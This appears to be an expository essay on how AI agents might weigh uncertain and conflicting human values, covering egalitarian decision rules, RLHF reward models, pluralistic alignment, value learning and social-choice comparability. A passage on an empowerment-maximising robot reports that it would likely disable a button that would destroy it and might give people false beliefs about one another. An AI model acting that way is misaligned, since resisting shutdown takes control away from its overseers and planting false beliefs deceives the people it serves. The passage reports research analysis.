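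## Is doubt about one person's values the same as disagreement between people?

A cook is leaving a pot of soup for whoever uses the kitchen next and wonders whether to add coriander. Compared with plain soup, coriander is worth ten points to someone who likes it and costs one point to someone who doesn't. The candidate set contains both value functions, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Adding coriander then scores

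0.9·10 + 0.1·(−1) = 8.9 under the expected-value rule,

min(10, −1) = −1 under the worst-case rule,

0.9·0 + 0.1·(−1) = −0.1 under the loss-only rule.

Plain soup is the reference state and scores 0 each time, so the cook adds coriander only under the expected-value rule. Alamdari and colleagues let the weight of 0.9 mean either that one student will eat the soup and has a 90 per cent chance of liking coriander, or that ten students will share it and nine are known to like coriander. The scores are the same in both cases, but plain soup is much easier to defend in one than in the other.

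### One eater or ten

If there is one eater, only one of the two value functions is real. If she likes coriander, nobody loses anything when the cook adds it. A cook who leaves it out gives up a very likely gain of ten points to protect her from an unlikely loss of one, and both the gain and the loss would have been hers. Under the loss-only rule, the cook would leave it out even if the chance of a loss were one in a million, as long as doing so took no effort. The cook may have other reasons for caution, since the eater may want to decide for herself or the estimate of 0.9 may be wrong. These are reasons to ask her or to distrust the estimate, but they don't show that a likely gain for her cannot make up for a small risk to her.

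With ten eaters, one student is certain to lose and gets none of the ninety points that the other nine gain. An argument from the separateness of persons, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), rests on this difference. One person can reasonably accept a loss for a larger gain, because the same person gets both. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which judges actions by everyone's total welfare, extends this reasoning to a whole society as if its members were a single person.

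The argument removes one reason for offsetting losses with gains, but it doesn't show that offsetting is always wrong. Few people would call it unjust to give nine students ten points each if the tenth lost one point. The argument also doesn't fit the loss-only rule very well. That rule adds up different people's losses, so ten people who lose one point each count as much as one person who loses ten, although none of the ten loses more than one point. If we shouldn't treat many people's gains and losses as one person's, adding up their losses needs a defence too.

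With ten eaters, the nine who like coriander can also compensate the one who doesn't. If each of the nine did the tenth student a favour that lowered their own score by 0.2 points and raised the tenth's by the same amount, everyone would be better off than with plain soup. This isn't possible with one eater, because a student who dislikes coriander can't get anything from the version of herself who would have liked it.

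The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for treating the two cases alike. He imagined an impartial observer who will be one of the people affected but doesn't know which one. To this observer, nine winners and one loser are a 90 per cent chance of winning. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, distinguish the imaginary lottery over who the observer will be from the real lottery over what will happen. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the observer averages over both in the same way. Grant and colleagues mention an objection by John Roemer and others that Harsanyi's approach reduces justice to the observer's prudence, but do not take a side. The objection is close to Rawls's. The ten students already know who they are, so the one who dislikes coriander faces a certain loss rather than a 10 per cent chance of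 one.

A designer who wants to refuse offsetting between people, but not within one person's prospects, can change where the minimum goes. The agent first averages over the hypotheses about each person i and only then compares the result with the reference state:

F(s′) = Σᵢ αᵢ · min( Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′), Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s₀) ).

For one student of unknown taste, this gives min(8.9, 0) = 0, so the cook may add the coriander. For ten students with known tastes and a coefficient of 0.1 each, it gives −0.1, as before. To use this formula, the agent has to know which of its value functions belong to the same person. A single list with one probability per function does not contain that information.

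### Averaging first or comparing first

An agent often faces both problems at once, because it is acting for several people and is unsure what each of them values. Suppose the cook remembers that one of two flatmates, A and B, loves curry and the other can't eat it, but not which is which. The cook can leave them a curry or a rice dish that both quite like. Each pair in the table gives A's value, then B's.

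| Dish | If A is the curry lover (probability ½) | If B is the curry lover (probability ½) | Average value | Lowest expected value | Expected lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | **5** | **5** | 0 |
| Rice | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The last two columns both look after the worse-off person, but in a different order. For the lowest expected value, the agent averages each person's value over the hypotheses and then takes the lower of the two averages:

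minᵢ Σₕ P(h)·Vᵢₕ(s′).

For the expected lowest value, it finds the worse-off person under each hypothesis and then averages:

Σₕ P(h)·minᵢ Vᵢₕ(s′).

Here h stands for a hypothesis about everyone's values at once. With the curry, A and B each have an expected value of 5, although one of them is certain to get 0.

In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues give a version for the worst-off person that uses the lowest expected value, so an agent following it would leave the curry. An agent would also leave the curry under their 2024 suggestion, which gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. They take this idea from the generalised Gini, a family of scores that weights people by their rank. A and B have equal expected returns, so the curry still scores 5. It would score only 2.5 if the agent ranked A and B separately under each hypothesis and gave the worse-off person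 a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25.

Their formula with a separate list for each person also omits whether A's good case coincides with B's, which affects the expected lowest value. The two lists show only that each flatmate has an even chance of 10 or 0. If they have the same taste, the expected lowest value of the curry is 5. If their tastes are independent, both love curry with probability ¼, and the expected lowest value is 2.5. If their tastes are opposite, it is 0. The curry beats the rice only if the chance that both love it is above 40 per cent, so the agent needs probabilities for combinations of people's values.

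### Equal chances or equal results

Economists call the two orders ex ante and ex post egalitarianism. An ex ante egalitarian wants to equalise people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, and an ex post egalitarian wants to equalise how people actually fare. The best-known argument for looking at prospects is an objection to Harsanyi, whose theorem about combining people's preferences showed that, under certain conditions, society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected that such a sum ignores fair chances.

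*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) illustrates the objection with a prize worth 4 that only one of two people, Ann and Bob, can have. We can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. The total is 4 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. An ex post egalitarian is indifferent too, because someone always ends up with 0. Diamond thought the coin toss was better. Ranking the options by the lowest expected value also favours the toss, because Bob expects 0 if Ann is given the prize, while each person expects 2 from the toss.

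Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, losing a fair draw is better for Bob than never having had a chance, and Bob's utility should already include the difference. If it does, the objection no longer applies. Fleurbaey credits the philosopher John Broome with defending this approach. Another difficulty is that after tossing the coin, an ex ante egalitarian seems to have a reason to toss it again, because the winner's prospects are now better than the loser's. Defenders of the view, such as Epstein and Segal, avoid this by fixing the moment at which prospects count.

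Ex ante egalitarianism also conflicts with a basic requirement of rational choice, which Fleurbaey calls dominance. We shouldn't prefer an option that leads to a worse outcome than another whatever the truth is. If we judge outcomes by how the worse-off flatmate fares, the curry is worse than the rice whether it is A or B who loves curry. An agent that maximises the lowest expected value still chooses the curry. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in the climate that will benefit either high or low latitudes at the other's expense, and will make the distribution of well-being worse in both cases. If everyone has an equal chance of benefiting, an ex ante egalitarian may consider the change harmless while knowing that its outcome will be bad.

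This is awkward for a machine that can ask people what they want. Suppose a note on the fridge shows who loves curry. If the agent doesn't read the note, it leaves the curry, which it scores at 5. After reading it, the agent would leave the rice whatever the note said, because the rice gives the worse-off flatmate 4 instead of 0. By the agent's own standard, reading the note would lower its score from 5 to 4. Fleurbaey cites a basic principle of decision theory that more information is always good, as long as acquiring it doesn't change the available actions.

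Ex post egalitarians satisfy dominance but give up the Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it is better for everyone. Applied to expected values, the principle favours the curry, since A and B would each have an expected value of 5 instead of 4. Fleurbaey argues that the principle carries less weight for expected values than for final outcomes. One of the flatmates is certain to be worse off with the curry, so they can agree on it only if they don't know which one. He would give priority to the preferences they would have if they knew.

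His argument is even stronger when the doubt is about people's values. Ann and Bob probably know whether they like curry, but the cook doesn't. The expected value of 5 is the cook's estimate, not either flatmate's own view of the meal. The cook's ignorance also doesn't give them a fair chance in Diamond's sense. If the cook tossed a coin for a prize every week, Ann and Bob would each win about half the time, but if the cook makes curry every week, the same flatmate goes hungry every time. In cases like this, the expected lowest value seems the better score. The ex ante view is more plausible if the agent uses a random draw, for example to decide whose favourite dish to cook.

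### Fleurbaey's compromise

Looking at results first can go wrong even when everyone ends up equally well off. A common ex post formula transforms each person's utility with a function φ that flattens out as utility rises, adds up the transformed utilities and takes the expected value. Let φ be the square root. Suppose one option gives either 9 to everyone or 1 to everyone, with equal probability, and the other gives everyone 4.5 for certain. The average of √9 and √1 is 2, and √4.5 is about 2.12, so the formula favours the certain 4.5. But the gamble gives each person an expected utility of 5 and cannot create any inequality. Fleurbaey objects that a concern for equality shouldn't make the evaluator more cautious than the people themselves in such a case.

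His solution is to convert each outcome back into ordinary utility before averaging. For every possible outcome, the agent finds the equally-distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it:

e = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n ).

It then takes the expected value of e. In the gamble, e is 9 or 1, which averages 5, so the agent accepts it. For the curry, e is the square of (√10 + √0)/2, or 2.5, whichever flatmate loves it. The rice has an e of 4, so the agent keeps the rice. (The square root works only for non-negative utilities, so a designer would need another φ for the step costs in the kitchen.) If φ is a straight line, e is the average and the agent is a utilitarian. The more φ bends, the closer e comes to the lowest value, so the expected lowest value is the extreme case of this approach.

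Fleurbaey proves that an evaluator must take this form if it satisfies dominance, follows the Pareto principle when there is no risk, and follows people's expected utilities when everyone is certain to end up equal. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) shows that a stronger Pareto condition narrows the choice further. If the evaluator must also maximise an expected utility, and people's attitudes to risk may not affect how it ranks outcomes that are certain, then under mild assumptions it must judge each outcome by the worst-off person.

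The drawback of the compromise is that people unaffected by a choice can change the decision. Suppose Ann can take a gamble that gives her 4.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, or have 2 for certain. The gamble's expected value is 2.2, so if Ann were the only person, the agent would let her take it. Now add Bob, who has 2 whatever happens. With φ as the square root, e is about 3.00 if Ann wins and 0.87 if she loses. The average is 1.93, compared with 2 if she doesn't gamble, so the agent now stops her.

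Fleurbaey takes this problem seriously because the dead are also unaffected by our choices. An evaluator that counts everyone who has ever lived would have to know how well past generations lived to decide on a risk to future ones. Leaving the dead out avoids this, but then the evaluation depends on when the evaluator makes it. Fleurbaey also shows that the problem is hard to avoid. If we keep dominance and require the evaluator to follow a group's expected utilities when the group shares the same risk and everyone else's situation is fixed, the evaluator must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities. This rules out any concern with inequality.

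| Score | Dish it favours | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | Curry | Any concern for how value is distributed |
| Lowest expected value | Curry | Dominance |
| Expected value of e, including the expected lowest value | Rice | The Pareto principle for expected values, and independence from unaffected people |

The loss of independence is tolerable for an agent that looks after two flatmates, because it can easily include both in its candidate set. The loss is much harder to accept when that set includes nearly everyone, as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle would require.

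### One reward model for many people

The same confusion between doubt and disagreement arises when a machine learns values from data. Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, fit a reward model that gives each response a score, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual way to fit the model assumes that a person with utility function u prefers response a to response b with probability

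e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which e is the base of natural logarithms. It treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single utility function. If responses a and b split the votes 80 to 20, the model puts the utility of a above that of b by ln 4, or about 1.4. The result is the same whether each person wavers between the two or 80 per cent always prefer a and 20 per cent always prefer b.

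In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the model learns in the second case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the model's input. For example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money.

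Suppose 80 per cent of the students lose one point if the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20 per cent gain ten. The average is a gain of 1.2 points, so an agent using the expected-value rule would mention it. The reward model learns only that 80 per cent of the comparisons went against mentioning the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each response wins against the others. This voting rule doesn't always follow the majority. If three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others by three votes to two, an average of 60 per cent. But B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70 per cent, so B ranks first. *Open Problems in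 Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) builds on this result to argue that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Such comparisons show how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them, so an agent can't reliably use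 them to apply the expected-value rule.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. They point out that the range represents hidden context, not doubt due to limited data, so it needn't shrink as the data grow. They tested the method on comparisons, half judging helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1 per cent of the time when they used its average score, but 13.4 per cent when they judged each response by the lowest 1 per cent of its range. The improvement came from using this nearly worst-case score, which the method makes possible. The distributional model's accuracy at recognising helpful responses was 66.2 per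 cent with either score.

A range of scores still doesn't show which scores belong to which people. Hidden context includes one person's inconsistency as well as differences between people, and the model estimates a separate range for each option. Suppose that half the users value the present kitchen at 0 and half at 10, and that the same split holds after a change. Perhaps nobody gained or lost anything, or perhaps half the users lost ten points and the other half gained ten. The loss-only score is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, and an agent can't tell from the two ranges which case is right.

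### Models of individual people

More recent work fits a reward function to each person. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model shows someone examples of an agent's behaviour, asks for criticism and suggests considerations they may have overlooked. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on that person's behalf. In two studies with 30 participants in total, its judgements were 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a similar method without the reflective dialogue. In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully, and their ideas of respect differed widely. The paper argues that separate models let designers choose openly how to balance people's values, for instance in favour of the worst-off. It also cites psychological research suggesting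 that people often form their preferences while thinking about a new question. If so, people are themselves partly unsure of what they value.

Holding a long conversation with each person is feasible for thirty people but difficult for a large population, so several methods assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared components. The first stage of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basic reward functions and, for each person, a set of weights that sum to one. Later stages use the resulting models to represent potential members of a jury. These weights look like the probabilities in a candidate set, but they have a third meaning: how much each reward function matters to the person. A student with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 cares mostly about one thing and a little about another, and there may be little uncertainty about those weights.

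That method requires a record of who gave each answer, but the one in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) works without names. It represents each recorded piece of behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the numbers of the rejected behaviour from those of the preferred one. It then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers. Kalra and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks such as driving on a highway, their method predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier method that requires names, and that the resulting behaviour scored competitively.

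Their weights don't show how sure the agent is about the new user. The formula makes each weight proportional to

exp(average log-probability of the user's answers).

Because the weights depend on the average, a hundred answers of the same kind produce the same weights as one. The agent therefore ends up with the same single reward function for the user and acts on it in the same way. Using the sum instead would make this Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities, and the weights would usually settle on one direction as the answers accumulated.

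This matters because the models still make many mistakes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them with pairs of responses that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and finds that the best current reward models struggle. An agent that gives each flatmate a single learned function, with probability 1, separates A from B but discards its doubts about both. If it has confused the two, it can leave the curry for the one who can't eat it and still expect both to be happy.

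## What can be learned about others' values, and can they be compared?

If an agent has confused A with B, its candidates are wrong, and no way of combining them will fix that. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, noting that an agent with inaccurate probabilities may fail to accommodate people or even harm them. An agent could find its candidates by imagining itself in the others' place, watching what they do, or asking them. Each method can miss what someone values, and even when it succeeds, it doesn't show how the size of one person's gains compares with another's.

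### Imagining oneself in their place

The least demanding method is for the agent to imagine itself as the next user, which requires no information about anyone else's abilities. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own method in four versions of the kitchen. For each cook, they counted the steps taken and subtracted the number the cook would have needed starting from the initial kitchen and ignoring everyone else. The table gives the acting agent's difference first and the next cook's second, and ∞ means the next cook could not complete the task.

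| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the next cook | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Imagine oneself as the next cook | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Use the next cook's value function | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the remaining ingredients spoil if the agent leaves the fridge open, and closing it takes one step. In Cookies, the next cook needs a hot oven, and preheating takes two steps, one to turn the oven on and one to wait. The acting agent doesn't need the oven, but turning it on before leaving saves the next cook both steps. Imagination works in these two cases because whatever would help the agent also helps the next cook.

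In Peanut the next cook is allergic, and in Salt the next cook is shorter than the agent, but the agent takes neither difference into account. An agent without an allergy loses a point by taking a second step to clean and gains nothing from it, and a tall agent finds the top shelf as convenient as a lower one.

The agent would avoid both failures if it gave even a small probability to the next cook being different from itself. In Salt, any positive probability of a short successor breaks the tie. In Peanut, suppose that being unable to cook counts as a loss of 50 points and both caring coefficients are 1. Under the expected-value rule, the agent then takes the second step if the chance of an allergy is above 2 per cent. Imagining itself as the next cook was therefore less of a problem than failing to consider anyone else.

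The agent in these runs had only one candidate, so the worst-case rule would have led to the same choices. The loss-only rule should lead to different choices only in Cookies, where the agent would leave the oven off because preheating takes a step and earns no credit under that rule.

Another method, Empathic Q-learning, uses the agent's own goals as well as its abilities. As Alamdari and colleagues describe it, the agent estimates another's reward by working out what reward it would get if the two swapped positions. This requires the two to have at least some rewards in common. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for eating peanuts would leave some out for the cook, who is allergic to them.

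Economists who use an impartial observer set a harder task: the observer must imagine having the other person's preferences and then rank the options exactly as that person would. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can do this fully. They write that an observer, Alice, can take on some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of them, and not the same ones for both. If so, her comparison of the two lives leaves out different features of each.

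### Watching what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is the best way to collect some unknown reward, and looks for a reward function under which that is true. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because nothing else would have earned more. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

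Other ambiguities matter more in practice. A student who never salts her food may dislike salt, or she may be unable to reach it. Moving the shaker to a low shelf would help her a lot in the second case but not at all in the first. If the agent also allows for people making mistakes, more explanations fit. A student who often burns the rice may like it that way, or she may be distracted.

Watching the same behaviour for longer doesn't settle such questions. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each explanation's probability by how well that explanation predicted what the agent saw. If "dislikes salt" starts at 0.75 and "can't reach it" at 0.25, and both predict saltless meals equally well, a year of saltless meals leaves the probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25. The agent can learn which explanation is more likely only when the situation changes, for instance when somebody leaves the salt on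 the counter. Until then, the expected-value and loss-only rules depend on the starting probabilities, and the worst-case rule depends on whether the designer thought of the second explanation.

When several reward functions fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to add a criterion that picks one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list several such criteria, including measures of entropy, which favour explanations that assume as little as possible beyond the data. The choice then depends on the criterion as well as the behaviour. An agent acting for others would do better to keep the competing reward functions as candidates.

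Their own method separates what a value means from how much someone cares about it. It scores how well each action fits each value, then gives each agent a set of weights on those scores. It learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, but somebody has to supply the list of relevant values first. They test it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a network based on Shanghai's roads. They point out that the values in the driving test are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choices don't show whether she cares about time or money.

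### Asking

An agent can ask people about hypothetical situations that it never gets to observe. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how hospitals should allocate donor hearts. Earlier surveys had asked which of two patients should come first, but the researchers think that question confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, described by six measures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance the hearts travel.

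Without further assumptions, such questioning could go on almost indefinitely. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if people's utility can be any function that never falls when a measure improves, then finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of measures. They therefore assume that utility is a weighted sum,

u(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₆·x₆.

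Each answer then rules out all the weights that would have led to the opposite answer. The method begins with up to 30 questions chosen to rule out as much of the remaining range as possible, then switches to a slower procedure that is certain to finish. If every answer is accurate, the weights it returns are within a chosen distance ε of the person's true weights, and the expected number of questions grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of measures.

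The 26 people who completed the survey needed an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74) to reach an ε of 0.05. Zilberstein and colleagues then gave each person ten more comparisons chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding comparisons the person found too close to call. The guarantee holds only for people whose utility is a weighted sum and who answer without error, and the missed predictions suggest that real people don't quite fit that description. Language models that were also given people's explanations of their choices did no better. For the 13 people who wrote explanations, the best language model predicted 79.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum.

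Even perfect answers show only how someone trades one measure against another, not how much she cares overall, because she would give the same answers if we multiplied all her weights by ten. Asking about gambles doesn't solve this. If Ann is indifferent between tea and an even chance of coffee or water, tea lies halfway between coffee and water on her scale. But as Mongin and Pivato explain, such choices fix a utility function U only up to its zero and its unit, since a·U + b gives the same choices for any positive a and any b. These choices therefore don't show how Ann's scale compares with Bob's.

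### Helping without knowing the goal

Another approach is to stop guessing what people want and protect their ability to pursue whatever it turns out to be. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose this because, they argue, people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't identify them. For them, a goal g is any set of states that someone might want to reach, and C(g) is the probability that the person reaches it when trying to, discounted for delay. The person's power is

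I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂(1 + 1), or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results, has log₂(4 · ¼), or none. The measure therefore favours things that people can reliably bring about.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested a version of this in a gridworld in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A person wanted to reach a certain square but was behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without estimating which square the person wanted. This was a favourable case, because opening the door helps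 with every goal on the far side. The test doesn't show what happens when making one goal reachable blocks another.

Counting goals can mislead in such conflicts. A lamp that can shine in eight colours adds three bits to someone's power, as much as a free choice among eight meals, even if the person cares far more about the meals. Alamdari and colleagues similarly object that an older measure of empowerment might be influenced by features nobody wants to control. The robot also needs a model of how people would behave given each goal, so it still has to learn something about them.

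Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to have some good habits, such as asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. They also expect that in most cases it would disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would otherwise lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in which the robot starts with no opinion about people's goals and updates as it learns. The plain sum over goals then becomes an expected value, much as with a candidate set.

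To combine different people's power, they use a formula that gives less weight to those who already have a lot:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I),

where the sum covers all the people and ξ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. If ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for the other's loss of that last bit. If there are three people, large enough gains for two of them can. Adding people up in this way requires a common scale. Heitzig and Potham get one from the fact that C(g) always lies between 0 and 1, which they say prevents anyone with enormous utilities from dominating the total. But this means that reaching a goal counts the same for everyone, whether the goal is clean water or a seat by the window.

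### What each rule has to compare

The economist Amartya Sen found a precise way to identify what a rule assumes about such scales, which Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. We decide which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning, and require that a rule rank the options the same way before and after any such change.

Under unit comparability, we can say whether Ann gains more than Bob loses, but not which of them is better off. We may then replace each person's values Vᵢ by aᵢ + b·Vᵢ, where b is positive and the same for everyone, but aᵢ can differ between people. Under level comparability, we can say which of them is worse off, but we cannot compare gains. We may then replace every Vᵢ by φ(Vᵢ), where φ is any strictly increasing function that is the same for everyone.

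The expected-value rule needs comparable units. Writing pᵢ for the probability of candidate i, we get

Σ pᵢ·(aᵢ + b·Vᵢ(s)) = Σ pᵢ·aᵢ + b·Σ pᵢ·Vᵢ(s).

The first sum is the same in every state and b is positive, so the ranking doesn't change. If each person had a different b, the weights would change from pᵢ to pᵢ·bᵢ, which could change the ranking.

The worst-case rule needs comparable levels. An increasing φ never changes which of two numbers is lower, so

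min φ(Vᵢ(s)) = φ(min Vᵢ(s)).

But if we add a different constant to each person's values, someone else may become the worst off.

Under the loss-only rule, the constants cancel, because a loss is a difference between two values of the same person:

Σ pᵢ·max( (aᵢ + b·Vᵢ(s₀)) − (aᵢ + b·Vᵢ(s)), 0 ) = b·Σ pᵢ·max( Vᵢ(s₀) − Vᵢ(s), 0 ).

So this rule needs comparable units, like the expected-value rule, and never has to establish who is worse off.

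The next table shows the effect for the five people on a line. It gives the best position for the tool when only the values of the person at 10 change.

| Change | Expected value | Worst case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Add 20 | 2 | **1.5** | 8 |
| Multiply by 10 | **10** | **9.1** | 8 |

After the addition, the person at 10 is never the worst off, so the worst-case rule considers only the other four and puts the tool halfway between 0 and 3. After the multiplication, each step counts ten times as much for the person at 10, who therefore outweighs the other four under the expected-value rule. The worst-case rule then puts the tool where x = 10·(10 − x), which is 100/11, or about 9.1.

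The loss-only rule seems immune only because we can tell, without comparing people, that leaving the tool at 8 hurts nobody. Units matter as soon as some loss is unavoidable. When something blocked position 8, the agent chose 7 over 9. After the multiplication, putting the tool at 7 takes ten points from the person at 10, so the agent chooses 9.

Units also matter when the agent weighs losses against its own reward. Suppose it has carried the tool to 7 and could return it to 8 in one step, with both coefficients at 1. With the original values, the expected loss is 0.2, too little to justify a step. After the multiplication, it is 2, so the agent returns the tool. The worst-case rule has the same problem, because comparable levels are enough to rank the final states but not to decide how many steps an improvement in the lowest value is worth.

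With discounting, even adding a constant to everyone's values can change what the agent does. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the agent wandered forever to avoid a score of −2.4. If we add 20 to everyone's values, the score becomes 17.6 and the agent leaves at once, although the ranking of the positions is unchanged.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed how far the available comparisons determine the rule. They ask that an option be better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, that people's names make no difference, and that the ranking of two options depend only on people's values for those two. If only units are comparable, the sum of everyone's values is the one rule that satisfies all of this. They adapted the proof from a result about decisions under uncertainty, where the numbers belong to possible states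 of the world instead of people. Roberts notes that if names may matter, weighted sums are possible too, which is the form the expected-value rule takes with unequal probabilities.

If only levels are comparable, d'Aspremont and Gevers need two more conditions to single out one rule, leximin. People who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not always favour the best off. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each option and, if they are equally badly off, the next worst off, and so on. The plain worst-case rule stops at the first comparison, so it can treat two options as equal when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

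The same rescalings leave the rankings of both the sum and the loss-only rule unchanged, but the loss-only rule violates two of the conditions. It ignores gains above the reference state, so it can give a change that benefits everyone a score of zero. Its ranking of two states also depends on how people value a third, the reference state.

If we can't compare people in any way, no acceptable rule remains. Suppose Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x. Because we can rescale each person's values separately, nothing distinguishes Ann's side of the conflict from Bob's, so treating them alike means ranking x and y equally. Now let z be slightly better than x for both of them, but still worse than y for Bob. By the same reasoning, z and y rank equally. Then x and z must also rank equally, although both people prefer z. d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude from a theorem by the economist Kenneth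 Arrow that the only rule left is to follow one person's preferences. An agent that knows only what each person would choose for themselves is in this position.

Even when both units and levels can be compared, the rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In an example from Roberts, someone considers it equally good for two people to have 10 each or to have 8 and 14. If only levels and differences have meaning, that person must also consider 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, as good as 10 each, because these pairs only halve or double the distances from 10.

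This affects Fleurbaey's compromise between the average and the worst off. With the square root as φ, the agent chose the rice, worth 4 to each flatmate, over a curry worth 10 to one and 0 to the other. If we add 100 to every value, the rice scores 104 and the curry about 104.9, so the agent makes the curry instead. To use the compromise with a square root, a designer has to know what level of well-being counts as zero.

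### Choosing a common scale

Since neither behaviour nor answers provide a common unit, designers often impose one. Range normalisation rescales each person's values so that the worst available state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Mongin and Pivato call the sum of these values relative utilitarian and list several economists who have derived it from axioms. Variance normalisation rescales everyone's values to have the same variance across the available states. Both methods undo the changes in the table above, because they remove any constant added to one person's values and any multiplier applied to them.

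Range normalisation and variance normalisation can disagree. Suppose Ann loves one of ten dishes and is indifferent between the other nine, while Bob likes five and dislikes five. Range normalisation makes the difference between a good and a bad dish worth one point for both. The standard deviation of Ann's values is then 0.3 and that of Bob's is 0.5, so variance normalisation makes the difference worth 3.3 points for Ann and 2 for Bob. If the agent must choose between Ann's favourite and a dish that only Bob likes, the first method gives a tie and the second favours Ann. Range normalisation gives everyone the same difference in value between their best and worst states, while variance normalisation gives more influence to people who care intensely about a few states. Ann's and Bob's behaviour doesn't show which method is fairer.

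A stronger objection is that some people have more at stake than others. Suppose peanut sauce would be 100 points worse than no sauce for an allergic student, but one point better for each flatmate. If these are the only two options, range normalisation scales each person's difference to one point, so two flatmates outvote the allergic student. The designer could add a worse state to the scale, such as a house fire that would be 1,000 points worse than no sauce for each of them. The allergic student then loses about 0.1 points from the sauce, and each flatmate gains about 0.001. That seems much more reasonable, but only because the designer has assumed that the fire would be equally bad for everyone, which is itself a comparison between people.

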